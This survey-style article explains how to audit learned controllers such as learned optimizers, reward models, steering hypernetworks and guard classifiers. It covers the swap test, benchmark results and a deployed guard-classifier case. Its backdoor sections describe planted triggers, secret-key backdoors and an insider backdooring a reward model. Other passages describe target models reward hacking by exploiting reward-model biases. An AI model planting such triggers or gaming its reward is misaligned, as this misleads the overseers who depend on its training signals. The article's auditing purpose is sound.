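# Auditing the learned controllers that edit other models' behavior

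## What is a learned controller, and how can it go wrong?

A learned controller is a trained model whose output changes the behavior of a second model, the target. Some controllers compute the weight updates that train the target. Others add numbers to the target's internal activations while it runs, score its answers during training, or decide whether users see its answers. Researchers have mostly studied these systems in separate literatures with different vocabularies, and few describe their work as auditing controllers. The evidence about controllers' faults comes from work on learned optimizers, hypernetworks, reward models and guard classifiers.

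The controller is a function C that takes a context c (a prompt, a set of activations, a task description, or a gradient) and returns an edit u = C(c). The target then produces an output y = T(x; θ, u), where x is the target's input and θ is its own weights. Because the output depends on both θ and u, a bad output alone is not enough to determine which of the two models is at fault.

The definition covers only trained controllers, which excludes rules written by hand, such as keyword filters and Adam, the standard rule for turning gradients into weight updates. Adam strongly affects a target's behavior, but anyone can read it. The definition also excludes a single adapter that a developer trains once and attaches to a model. That adapter is itself an edit, so an auditor can test the edited model directly, whereas a controller keeps producing edits, including for contexts its developers never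 saw.

### The four families

| Family | Input | Edit | Training objective | Moment of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | Gradients of the target's loss, with running statistics from earlier steps | A weight update | Low loss in the training runs it steers | Training |
| Reward model | A prompt and one of the target's answers | A score, which a training algorithm converts into a weight update | Agreement with human preference judgments | Training |
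| Hypernetwork | A task description, document, prompt or set of activations | A LoRA adapter or a steering vector | Low loss of the edited target on the desired outputs | Adaptation or run time |
| Guard classifier | The conversation, or the target's activations | A decision to pass, block or reroute | Correct labels on harmful and harmless examples | Run time |

Learned optimizers replace rules like Adam with small neural networks. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as meta-learning over a distribution of tasks, which means that each training example is itself a training run. In *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), the target's gradient updates running statistics at each step, and a small network turns those statistics into a proposed change for every parameter. The algorithm rescales the proposal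 to a standard size, multiplies it by a step size that a person has chosen, and subtracts the result from the weights. The researchers trained the small network using runs of 100 to 2,000 steps on image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel pictures. They favored versions with a low average loss over the run, but nothing in this procedure guarantees sensible updates on a language model.

A reward model turns human preferences into a number. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model to give the chosen answer the higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then shifts the target's weights toward high-scoring answers. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe millions of such judgments in *Interpreting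 Black Box Reward Models* and warn that reward models absorb labeling artifacts along with the preferences. A score changes the target only when a training algorithm acts on it, but the changes remain even if developers delete the reward model after training.

Hypernetworks produce the edit directly, most commonly as a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank weight update added to a frozen model. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gębala, 2026) builds the adapter from two thin matrices, A of size d × r and B of size r × d, with r smaller than d and a fixed scaling coefficient α, so that the original weight matrix W becomes W + αAB. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W, so a network can plausibly output the whole adapter at once. In ordinary LoRA, developers find A and B by training, whereas a hypernetwork computes them from a context in one forward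 pass. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes Doc-to-LoRA as doing this from a document. A hypernetwork can produce an adapter once per task or update the model during a task. For example, *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights at test time from a supervisor's verbal feedback.

The system can also add a steering vector u to the target's activations h at some layer, so that h becomes h + u, and leave the weights unchanged. Developers often compute one vector per behavior, but in *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork that outputs a new vector for each pair of prompt and steering request.

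Guard classifiers screen what passes between the target and its users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design built at Anthropic in which a probe that uses little compute checks all traffic by taking a weighted sum of the target's activations. Whatever the probe flags goes to a stronger ensemble that examines the response alongside the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, developers generate synthetic training examples from written rules about what the target may help with.

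A classifier outputs a probability, and people choose a threshold to turn it into a decision. For one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This fixed how often each system interrupted ordinary users, but not how much harmful material got through. Testers found serious gaps about twice as often in one system as in the other.

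### A deployed case

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with guard classifiers between the model and the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, so the safeguards distinguish the two products. When a classifier detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. In the notation above, u is "reroute", and y comes from a different set of weights.

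In the apps, a flagged request went to Opus automatically, while the main programming interface by default blocked it and returned a reason, so the same request could lead to different edits. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover memory, files and web search results as well as the user's message, and that text the user never typed can set off a block. An audit that used only typed prompts would leave part of the controller's input untested.

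A different kind of safeguard covered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. In the original system card, Anthropic announced that it would limit the model's effectiveness on these requests through altered prompts, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (the group of methods that includes LoRA), and that users would not see this happen (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company then apologized and made the safeguard visible.

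The first version was a composite controller, in which a classifier chose when to apply an edit inside the target model. A user who received a somewhat worse answer could not tell whether the edit or ordinary variation in quality had caused it.

Even the visible safeguards interfered with measurement. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The scores they did obtain measured the combined behavior of the target model and its controller.

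### Misgeneralization, backdoors and reward hacking

Judging whether an edit is wrong requires a standard, so let C*(c) be the edit that the developers intended for context c. An edit can be correct by this standard and still annoy the user. At Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic chose to reroute most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. Sending a student's question about cell division to Opus was therefore correct under that policy, but sending a request for a poem there would have been an error.

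A controller misgeneralizes when it makes wrong edits, which no one intended, on inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem. Two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data, and which one the developers get depends on chance and the network's inductive biases. Sometimes the resulting network simply breaks on new data. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated penalties.

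For controllers, competent failures are probably worse than incompetent ones. Somebody will notice if a hypernetwork's adapter reduces the target model's text to gibberish, but perhaps nobody will if the adapter makes the target answer fluently from the wrong document. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when a reward model has a systematic bias, improving the rest of the system can do harm, because the system then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

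A backdoor is a deliberately planted fault that stays inactive until a particular input feature, the trigger, appears. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, require that the trigger reliably produce the result the planter wants and that performance on clean inputs stay about the same. For a controller C, let C₀ be a matched clean control, a model with the same training but without the fault. Then C(c) ≈ C₀(c) on ordinary contexts, and C(c) is the planter's edit when c contains the trigger. Ordinary testing compares behavior on ordinary contexts, where the two models behave about the same.

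Reward hacking is scoring well on a training signal without doing what the designers meant the signal to measure. Shah and colleagues call it specification gaming and attribute it to a flaw in the designers' specification. They contrast it with goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the specification is correct.

These definitions leave hard cases at every boundary, including the one between backdoors and misgeneralization. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes a standard image classifier toward the label "tennis ball", and deer antlers do the same for "deer" on another dataset, though nobody planted either effect. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts like these in clean models. These features behave like triggers, and they count as misgeneralization only because nobody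 planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can separate a planted trigger from a natural feature. An auditor who finds a trigger in a guard classifier has therefore found a fault but doesn't yet know whether anyone planted it. A thorough search for natural weaknesses doesn't settle the question either, because *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a planted fault can depend on a secret key known only to the planter and associates.

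The textbook example on the border between misgeneralization and reward hacking is a game-playing agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin, but learns to run to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts this as misgeneralization because the reward matched what the designers wanted. If they had wanted the agent to collect the coin but rewarded it for reaching the end, the same behavior would have been reward hacking.

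Controllers make it harder to distinguish reward hacking from misgeneralization. Sodhi and colleagues examined a reward model for web pages that gave the higher score to the better-looking of two pages, even though that page's buttons did not work. The raters had compared pages for aesthetics, so the reward model had learned what they taught it, and the mistake would be to treat its score for looks as a score for quality. A target that then built attractive pages with broken buttons would be hacking its reward, even though the controller had generalized correctly. If the raters had instead clicked the buttons, and the reward model had learned to favor looks because working pages in the training set usually looked good, the controller would be misgeneralizing.

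The same failure can involve both a backdoor and reward hacking, because the two labels can describe different models. For example, an insider might arrange for a reward model to give top marks to any answer containing a certain phrase. The target then comes across the phrase during training and starts using it in all its answers. In this case, the reward model has a backdoor and the target is reward hacking.

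### Two training signals

The insider example depends on distinguishing two training signals, which the term "reward hacking" tends to blur. The controller is trained on one signal and, if it is a reward model, supplies the other to the target. Either model can then score well on its signal for bad reasons.

A learned optimizer could game its training signal if its developers judged it only on short runs. Updates that lower the target model's loss quickly but leave it poorly placed to improve over a long run would score highly. Huang and colleagues describe existing meta-training as biased toward short runs, although a short-sighted optimizer might equally be misgeneralizing to longer ones. The target does not cause this fault, and the remedy is a better objective for the controller.

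A target games the controller when it learns to give answers that the reward model overrates. From one reward model, Sodhi and colleagues extracted a written rubric that gave heavy weight to concrete deliverables, even those with minor inaccuracies. They warn that training a target against this reward model could produce confident answers that are tailored to the request but contain errors noticeable only on closer review. This could happen even if the reward model fitted its preference data faithfully. Developers would then have to retrain the target as well as correct the reward model, because the target's weights would already encode the behavior.

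This problem mostly doesn't affect guard classifiers, because developers don't have to train the target model against the guard's verdicts. If they used those verdicts as a reward, the guard would become a reward model and have the same problems.

### Why approving some edits does not approve the rest

Any model gives different outputs for different inputs, but a controller also changes the model's weights. When a laboratory tests a fixed model, it ships the same weights it tested. With a hypernetwork, the user gets answers from W + C(c), a new model for every context, each with its own behavior over all possible inputs. *MoEGen* (2026) even generates adapters that depend on the individual input. An auditor might test a thousand such adapters on a thousand prompts each, and the next context would still produce weights that nobody had examined.

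An auditor who approves untested edits based on the tested ones assumes that similar contexts yield similar edits. That assumption is often reasonable for an honest controller, but a backdoor is designed to violate it, which is one reason sampling alone provides limited assurance.

The difficulty differs between families of controller. A guard classifier can make only a few edits, all easy to read, so the difficulty lies entirely in the range of contexts. A reward model's edit is a single number. One wrong number does little damage, but a consistent bias across many thousands of them does a lot. A learned optimizer's edits compound. Moudgil and colleagues ran theirs for 50,000 steps on one image task, and every update after the first started from weights that earlier updates had produced, so examining one update in isolation would reveal very little about where the run was heading.

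### The swap test

Since bad outputs belong to a pair of models, an auditor needs some way to assign the fault to one of them. The swap test does this by replacing the controller or the target with a trusted one and watching which of the two the fault follows. Here is an invented example, with the share of bad outputs in each combination:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect controller | 12% | 11% |
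| Trusted controller | 1% | 1% |

Replacing the controller lowers the rate of bad outputs by 11 percentage points on target A and 10 on target B, while replacing the target barely changes it, so the fault is in the controller. With 1,000 test prompts in each cell, chance could move the 12% and 11% rates by about two points either way. The one-point difference between them could therefore be chance, but the differences between the rows are far too large for that.

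If target A had shown 12% under both controllers and target B 1% under both, the fault would lie in target A. A table with 12% in one cell and 1% in the other three would suggest a problem with that combination of controller and target, such as a steering vector that is harmless in most models but disturbs something in this one.

Real comparisons do not always test all four combinations of controller and target. When Cunningham and colleagues compared an older guard system with a newer one, the older system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one protected Claude Opus 4, so controller and target changed together. They argue from earlier results that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That may well be right, but running the two missing combinations would have tested it directly.

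The test works only if the trusted controller does the same job as the suspect one, because a controller that makes no edits will often look clean. The prompts must also include contexts in which the fault appears, because a backdoored controller whose trigger never comes up would score 1% throughout the table. Hypernetworks are harder to test in practice because an adapter fits only target models whose weight matrices have the right dimensions.

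The timing of the swap matters most for controllers that act during training. Suppose training with a reward model has made a target bluff. Replacing the reward model with a trusted one afterwards won't remove the bluffing, because it is now in the target's weights, and the table will wrongly show a fault that follows the target. To run the test properly, the auditor has to train each untrained target under each controller, preferably several times, since two runs with the same controller can differ by chance. Swapping a guard classifier only requires a configuration change.

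## What happens to learned optimizers on tasks unlike their training tasks?

Training the same network once with a learned optimizer and once with Adam is a swap test, since only the controller changes. Researchers run these comparisons to find which optimizer is faster, but the results also show how a learned controller misgeneralizes. Failure is easier to measure here than with most other controllers because it can be seen in the network's loss.

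### One training run inside another

Developers train a learned optimizer in two nested loops. The inner loop is an ordinary training run on a small network, with an edit computed at each step t from the gradient gₜ and the running statistics sₜ:

uₜ = C(gₜ, sₜ; φ),  θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − uₜ

Here φ stands for the optimizer's own weights. The outer loop changes φ to lower the target's loss L, averaged over the T steps of the run and over many tasks:

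minimize over φ: J(φ) = E[(1/T) Σₜ L(θₜ)]

Backpropagating through hundreds of steps gives unreliable gradients, so developers usually find the direction by trial. They add a small random vector ε to φ and run the inner loop, subtract the same vector and run it again, then shift φ toward whichever version did better:

φ ← φ − β · ε · [J(φ + ε) − J(φ − ε)] / (2σ²)

In this formula, β is a step size and σ² is the variance of the entries of ε. Developers average the estimate over many draws of ε and repeat the process, often 100,000 times. J covers only the first T steps of the sampled tasks, so anything the optimizer does after step T is extrapolation.

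### VeLO and its re-evaluation

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) tried to solve the problem with scale. Its training tasks were generated by randomly sampling a type of network, a dataset, a loss function, a width and a depth. They ranged from image classifiers to transformers and included training other learned optimizers. Meta-training took about four weeks and 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). J was the loss at the end of each run instead of the average.

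The researchers tested VeLO on 83 tasks similar to its training tasks. They compared its speed with Adam's by estimating how many steps Adam, with a tuned step size, would need to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO, which supposedly needed no tuning, was faster on every task. It was more than 4 times faster on about half of them and more than 16 times faster on over 14%.

Metz and colleagues also looked for failures and found several. VeLO did worse than tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On a network that predicts the properties of materials, it did much better than the baseline for up to about 150,000 steps, but its results got worse in absolute terms from 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in meta-training. When a finished run was continued past its planned length, the loss tended to drift upward.

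Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO independently on four workloads from the MLCommons benchmark: image classification, MRI reconstruction, prediction of ad clicks, and a task on molecules. They compared it with five hand-written optimizers at default settings. Three claims failed:

- **No tuning.** VeLO needs to know the planned number of steps in advance. Planning for 75% of the time budget let it reach the training target on ad clicks but miss the one on molecules, and planning for 100% reversed the two results.
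- **Lower loss.** After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one workload and the lowest validation loss on only one other.
- **Faster training.** On a speed score from 0 to 1 for reaching training targets, measured in wall-clock time, Adam got 1.00 and VeLO 0.19.

VeLO came first in wall-clock time to validation targets, scoring 0.71 against 0.49 for the best hand-written rule. Rezk and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of VeLO's slow steps, because it takes fewer of them in the time allowed and so overfits less.

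Four workloads is a small sample, but the failures are stronger evidence because the baselines were untuned, and tuning could only have helped them. The molecule task is harder to interpret. Of the six MLCommons workloads Metz and colleagues had tested, it was the only one where VeLO lost to tuned Adam, but in the re-evaluation it was the only workload where VeLO had the lowest training loss. VeLO, whose outer loop had rewarded only low training loss, also had the highest validation loss there, though only just above Adam's.

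### Smaller optimizers and larger targets

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) meta-trained the learned optimizer Celo on only four small image-classification tasks, using about 24 GPU-hours. Celo consists of an update rule and a scheduler that varies the step size during the run. They trained the rule first, froze it and then trained the scheduler. They tested Celo on 17 other tasks, including transformers, recurrent networks and autoencoders.

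For each run, the researchers divided tuned Adam's final loss by Celo's, then dropped the top and bottom quarters of these ratios and averaged the rest. Celo scored 1.20, but only 0.89 when they trained both parts together, which they attributed to overfitting on the four tasks. This average leaves out the worst quarter of runs, which matter most to an auditor, but the researchers also reported a measure that counts only shortfalls against Adam. It was close to zero, at 0.01.

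All 17 tests lasted 2,000 steps, no longer than the longest meta-training runs, so they covered new architectures and data but not longer training. Moudgil and colleagues (2026) reported that Celo fails on large-scale tasks because it learns its own schedule. With their optimizer Celo2, people set the step size instead. After 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training, Celo2 trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than its training tasks, and beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It also beat them on an image task 25 times longer than any of its meta-training runs. The researchers tried seven step sizes per task for Celo2 and seven for AdamW.

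Without that tuning, Celo2 looks much weaker. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) compared several released optimizers with Adam at default settings on 12 unseen tasks. On average, VeLO was 4.5% ahead of Adam, and μLO, which uses scaling rules designed to carry over to wider networks, was 0.4% ahead. Celo2, with its published settings, was 6.0% behind. It beat Adam on six of nine graph-network tasks, but on a vision transformer it reached 15.9% accuracy against Adam's 25.4%. The transformer task differed from Celo2's training tasks in architecture, size, data and run length, so this result doesn't show which difference caused the lower accuracy.

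Huang and colleagues attribute failures on long runs to compounding errors and to how developers meta-train. Meta-training ordinarily restarts each inner run from random weights, so the optimizer is trained mostly on early steps and little on the later ones, where it tends to fail. The researchers therefore began most inner runs from a state saved when an earlier run reached its lowest loss. They also trained the optimizer to imitate a hand-written one at first, because introducing hard cases too early made meta-training unstable.

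For a vision transformer trained with a simple learned optimizer, the new method raised ImageNet accuracy from 32.1% with ordinary meta-training to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. A version of Celo2 trained this way beat both AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-written optimizer, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon beat it at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues concede that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-written ones do. As of late 2026, learned optimizers can handle long runs and billion-parameter models, but they do not reliably beat a well-tuned hand-written rule in those settings.

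### Why short training runs favor small steps

Developers can rarely afford inner runs as long as real ones, and Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that this biases what the outer loop selects. They used a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose minimum appears to jump around at random from step to step. If the true minimum is at zero, the expected loss above the minimum is ½ Σ hᵢ E[θᵢ²], where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i. One step of size α changes the mean squared distance as follows:

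E[θᵢ²] ← (1 − αhᵢ)² E[θᵢ²] + (αhᵢσᵢ)²

The first term is progress toward the minimum, and the second is jitter caused by noise of standard deviation σᵢ.

Take two directions. The steep one has curvature 1 and noise 1, and the optimizer starts at its minimum. The shallow one has curvature 0.01 and no noise, and the optimizer starts 10 units away. The formula then gives these values for the loss above the minimum:

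| Step size | At the start | After 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.350 |

A step size of 0.01 is the best choice for a single step, because anything larger adds more loss through jitter in the steep direction than it removes in the shallow one, but over 100 steps it makes almost no progress. The larger step size covers much of the distance in the shallow direction, and nearly half of its remaining loss is jitter, which a few small steps at the end would mostly remove.

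The bias needs both noise and unequal curvature, and training a neural network usually involves both. In experiments on real networks, Wu and colleagues found that meta-optimization over 100 steps chose step sizes that were orders of magnitude too small. This may be part of why Celo2 generalizes better than Celo, since a person now sets the step size, which the bias affects most. The bias is a weaker explanation for VeLO's poor performance beyond 200,000 steps, because VeLO was meta-trained on the final loss of complete runs. The more likely reason is that those runs were longer than the ones used in meta-training.

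### Reading the learned rule

An auditor who could read the optimizer's update rule could predict some of these failures without a training run. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) treated learned optimizers as dynamical systems and approximated them with linear equations, as earlier work had done for recurrent networks. They found familiar mechanisms: momentum (averaging past gradients), clipping (capping large gradients) and step-size schedules. They also found a new form of step-size adaptation. But a linear approximation is accurate only near the states where the analyst takes it, and an optimizer may move far from those states on an unfamiliar task.

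Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, looked for an explicit formula. They trained a recurrent optimizer on small digit classifiers, recorded its inputs and outputs, and used a genetic algorithm to evolve equations that reproduced them, much as others distill a reward model into a written rubric. One of the results was:

Δxₜ = 0.013 · e^(−0.835·asinh t) · [erfc(sinh gₜ + Σ cᵢ tanh gₜ₋ᵢ) − 1]

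The sum runs over the 20 most recent gradients and acts like momentum. The bracket always lies between −1 and 1, so no gradient, however large, can change a weight by more than the factor in front of the bracket. That factor is about 0.006 at step 1, 0.00016 at step 100 and 0.000003 at step 10,000. If the formula held that far, the optimizer would almost stop changing the weights well before the end of a long run, and an auditor could see this from one line of algebra.

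A formula fitted to recorded runs of a learned optimizer describes the optimizer only on those runs, and the optimizer might behave differently outside them, for example at step 10,000. A formula fitted to ordinary gradients would also miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the recordings. Large optimizers are even harder to interpret. Metz and colleagues studied VeLO mostly by observing its behavior, and found step sizes that differed by up to a factor of a million between parts of the same network being trained.

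Momentum, clipping and schedules are arithmetic on gradients and don't involve searching for a way to reach a goal. This distinguishes a learned optimizer from a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained model that itself searches possible actions or plans for ones that meet an internal objective. A learned optimizer can lower a target's loss without representing "low loss" as a goal, and a hidden goal isn't needed to explain its failures on long runs. The target could still become a mesa-optimizer, but that wouldn't make the learned optimizer one.

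### Testing one axis at a time

Many of the comparisons above changed several conditions at once, which works for ranking optimizers but makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure. An auditor should record the range of each condition in meta-training (run length, width, depth, architecture, data), then push one condition at a time beyond its range while holding the others fixed. For four conditions with five settings each besides the baseline, this takes 21 runs including the baseline, compared with 1,296 for every combination. The auditor should then run a few tests that change several conditions together, since real training jobs usually fall outside the meta-training range on more than one.

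A task can also differ from the training tasks in its starting point. VeLO's meta-training always began from random weights, and when Metz and colleagues used it to continue training a network that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss immediately spiked. Tests that varied only size or run length would not have revealed this problem.

Auditors need to measure both early progress and the final result, because either can mislead on its own. In the quadratic example, the worse step size leads after one step. Early progress can also make VeLO look worse than it is, because its loss can stay flat for much of a run and then drop steeply just before the planned end. The same caution applies to reward models, whose effects also build up over a training run, but much less to guard classifiers, which mostly judge each case separately.

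Matching a trusted optimizer does not show that a learned optimizer is working either, because both can stall on the same task. Choi and colleagues meta-trained their own optimizer on 160-step runs and report that it matched Adam on BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, with both runs ending at a loss of 7.41. A model with 4% as many parameters had reached about 3.5 with the same optimizer in the same number of steps, so both of the larger runs had probably stalled. Developers can also switch back to Adam when the training loss climbs, but that safeguard would have missed VeLO's problem on molecules. Its training loss there was the lowest of all, and only the validation loss showed a problem.

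## How well do edits generated by hypernetworks hold up on new requests?

A hypernetwork receives unfamiliar inputs more often than a learned optimizer does, because every new request requires a new edit. Its failures are also harder to measure, because checking whether a steering vector or an adapter worked means evaluating the edited model's output. Researchers mostly do this with another language model or a program that compares the output with a reference answer.

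### How HyperSteer turns a request into a vector

HyperSteer, the hypernetwork built by Sun and colleagues, takes two pieces of text: a user's prompt, such as a request to explain how to sort lists of numbers, and a steering request, such as an instruction to use C/C++ syntax. It then works in four steps:

1. The target reads the user's prompt, and the system records its activations at one layer.
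2. The hypernetwork, a trainable copy of the target without its later layers, reads the steering request. At each layer, a cross-attention module lets it draw on the recorded activations.
3. A small network converts the hypernetwork's final activation into a steering vector.
4. The system adds this vector to the target's activations at the chosen layer, at every token position, and the target writes its answer.

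Training changes only the hypernetwork's weights and keeps the target's weights frozen. It uses the ordinary language-modeling loss, which falls as the steered target assigns a higher probability to an example answer that satisfies the steering request. The roughly 16,000 steering requests came from labels for features inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google.

To score the results, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for following the prompt, for following the steering request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is zero if any of them is zero. The user prompts were new in every test, but only half of the tests used new steering requests:

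| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen requests | Gemma-2-2B, unseen | Gemma-2-9B, seen | Gemma-2-9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer without access to the user's prompt | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

Prompting, which means writing the request into the prompt, involves no training on particular requests, so its scores indicate how hard each set is. It did slightly better on the unseen requests, which suggests that they weren't harder. HyperSteer therefore probably dropped by 14% on the larger model and 18% on the smaller one because the requests were new.

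The unseen requests came from the same list of labels as the training requests, so they were a mild test of novelty. HyperSteer might do considerably worse on a request unlike anything on the list. Sun and colleagues also found that the score on unseen requests rose by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the number of training requests by a fixed factor.

An auditor would also want to know how the failures are distributed, which the average doesn't show. A score of 0.934 could come from a vector that half works on every prompt, or from one that works perfectly on 47% of prompts and fails completely on the rest.

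The judge's scores are somewhat noisy. In an earlier check of this scoring method on 30 answers per rater, the judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with people's scores, and people's scores correlated at 0.57 with one another. The judge thus agrees with people about as well as a single human rater does, which is enough for averages over hundreds of answers but not for deciding whether one particular edit worked. A model trained to get high scores from such a judge could also learn to exploit it, though HyperSteer's training did not use one.

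### The same edits in other languages

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope, a test suite with 15 metrics, and used it to compare 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. One metric measures whether the requested concept appears in the answer. Eleven measure side effects, including changes in relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. The other three cover transfer between languages and dependence on training data.

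No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing larger side effects overall. This ranking could depend on how much weight each side effect gets, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. Prompting was still unbeaten in over 99% of draws on both models, and in about 90% when the sampling favored weights concentrated on a few metrics.

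For their out-of-distribution test, the researchers chose each method's steering strength using English prompts, then kept it fixed for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The methods had already trained on the requested concepts, so only the language was new. They include two hypernetworks, HyperSteer and FLAS. FLAS learns which direction to push an activation, given the concept and the activation's current position, and makes three small pushes in succession instead of adding a single vector.

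In the table, the first number in each pair is for English and the second is the average for the other languages. Gains and losses are measured against the unsteered model in the same language, in points on the judge's 0-to-2 scale.

| Method and model | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, 2B | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 | 57% |
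| HyperSteer, 9B | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 76% |
| FLAS, 2B | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 43% |
| FLAS, 9B | 1.15 / 1.01 | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.18 / 0.31 | 70% |
| Prompting, 2B | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
| Prompting, 9B | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 95% |

HyperSteer inserted the concept just as reliably outside English, but the loss of relevance roughly doubled. A test that checked only for the concept would have missed this. Of the 13 methods with a sizable effect on the smaller model, 11 lost more relevance outside English and 9 lost more fluency.

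FLAS on the smaller model is an exception, losing more than half of its intended effect. Its loss of relevance also shrank, probably because a weaker edit disturbs less. Its chosen strength of 2.5 may have contributed. FLAS was trained with flow times between 0.5 and 2, so if strength and flow time are the same quantity, it was outside its training range even in English.

The two hypernetworks also need different amounts of data. With 144 labeled examples per concept, HyperSteer improved the larger model's overall score in English by 0.91 and FLAS improved it by 0.85. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, HyperSteer still gained 0.71, but FLAS gained only 0.17. Results for one hypernetwork are therefore a poor guide to how another will perform, even when both steer the same model toward the same concepts. The HyperSteer results also may not fully carry over to the original HyperSteer,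 because Yang and colleagues trained their own version with a smaller hypernetwork and 500 concepts.

### Turning text into adapters

Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes two hypernetworks that generate LoRA adapters instead of steering vectors. Text-to-LoRA generates an adapter from a description of a task. Its developers trained it on datasets of worked examples so that the adapted target model would assign a high probability to the correct answers.

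Doc-to-LoRA reads a document, and its training needs no correct answers. As Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, explain, the target serves as its own teacher. The teacher is the target with document c in its prompt, and the student is the same target with a generated adapter H(c) and no document. Training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights φ to bring the student's answers closer to the teacher's:

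minimize over φ: E[ KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) ) ]

Here x is a question about the document, y is the teacher's answer, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, with zero meaning they match.

To build the adapter, the frozen target first reads the document. At each layer, eight learned queries attend to the resulting activations and produce eight vectors, however long the document is. Each vector supplies one column of A and one row of B, which gives an adapter of rank 8. For a long document, the system makes an adapter for each chunk and stacks them, which is the same as adding up the weight updates: A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + …

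On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages, the adapted target reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. Generating the adapter took less than a second. Charakorn and colleagues also trained a simplified version to recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text. Although it trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, its recall was close to perfect on texts of up to about 40,000. So a hypernetwork can generalize to texts far longer than those it trained on, though this task requires remembering only one item.

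### Right passage, wrong fact

Derehag (2026) independently tested the released hypernetwork in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, using F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single passage, the target model, Gemma-2-2B, scored .755 with the adapter and .882 with the text in context. The adapter score is 86% of the in-context score, close to what Charakorn and colleagues had found, so the original result seems to hold up.

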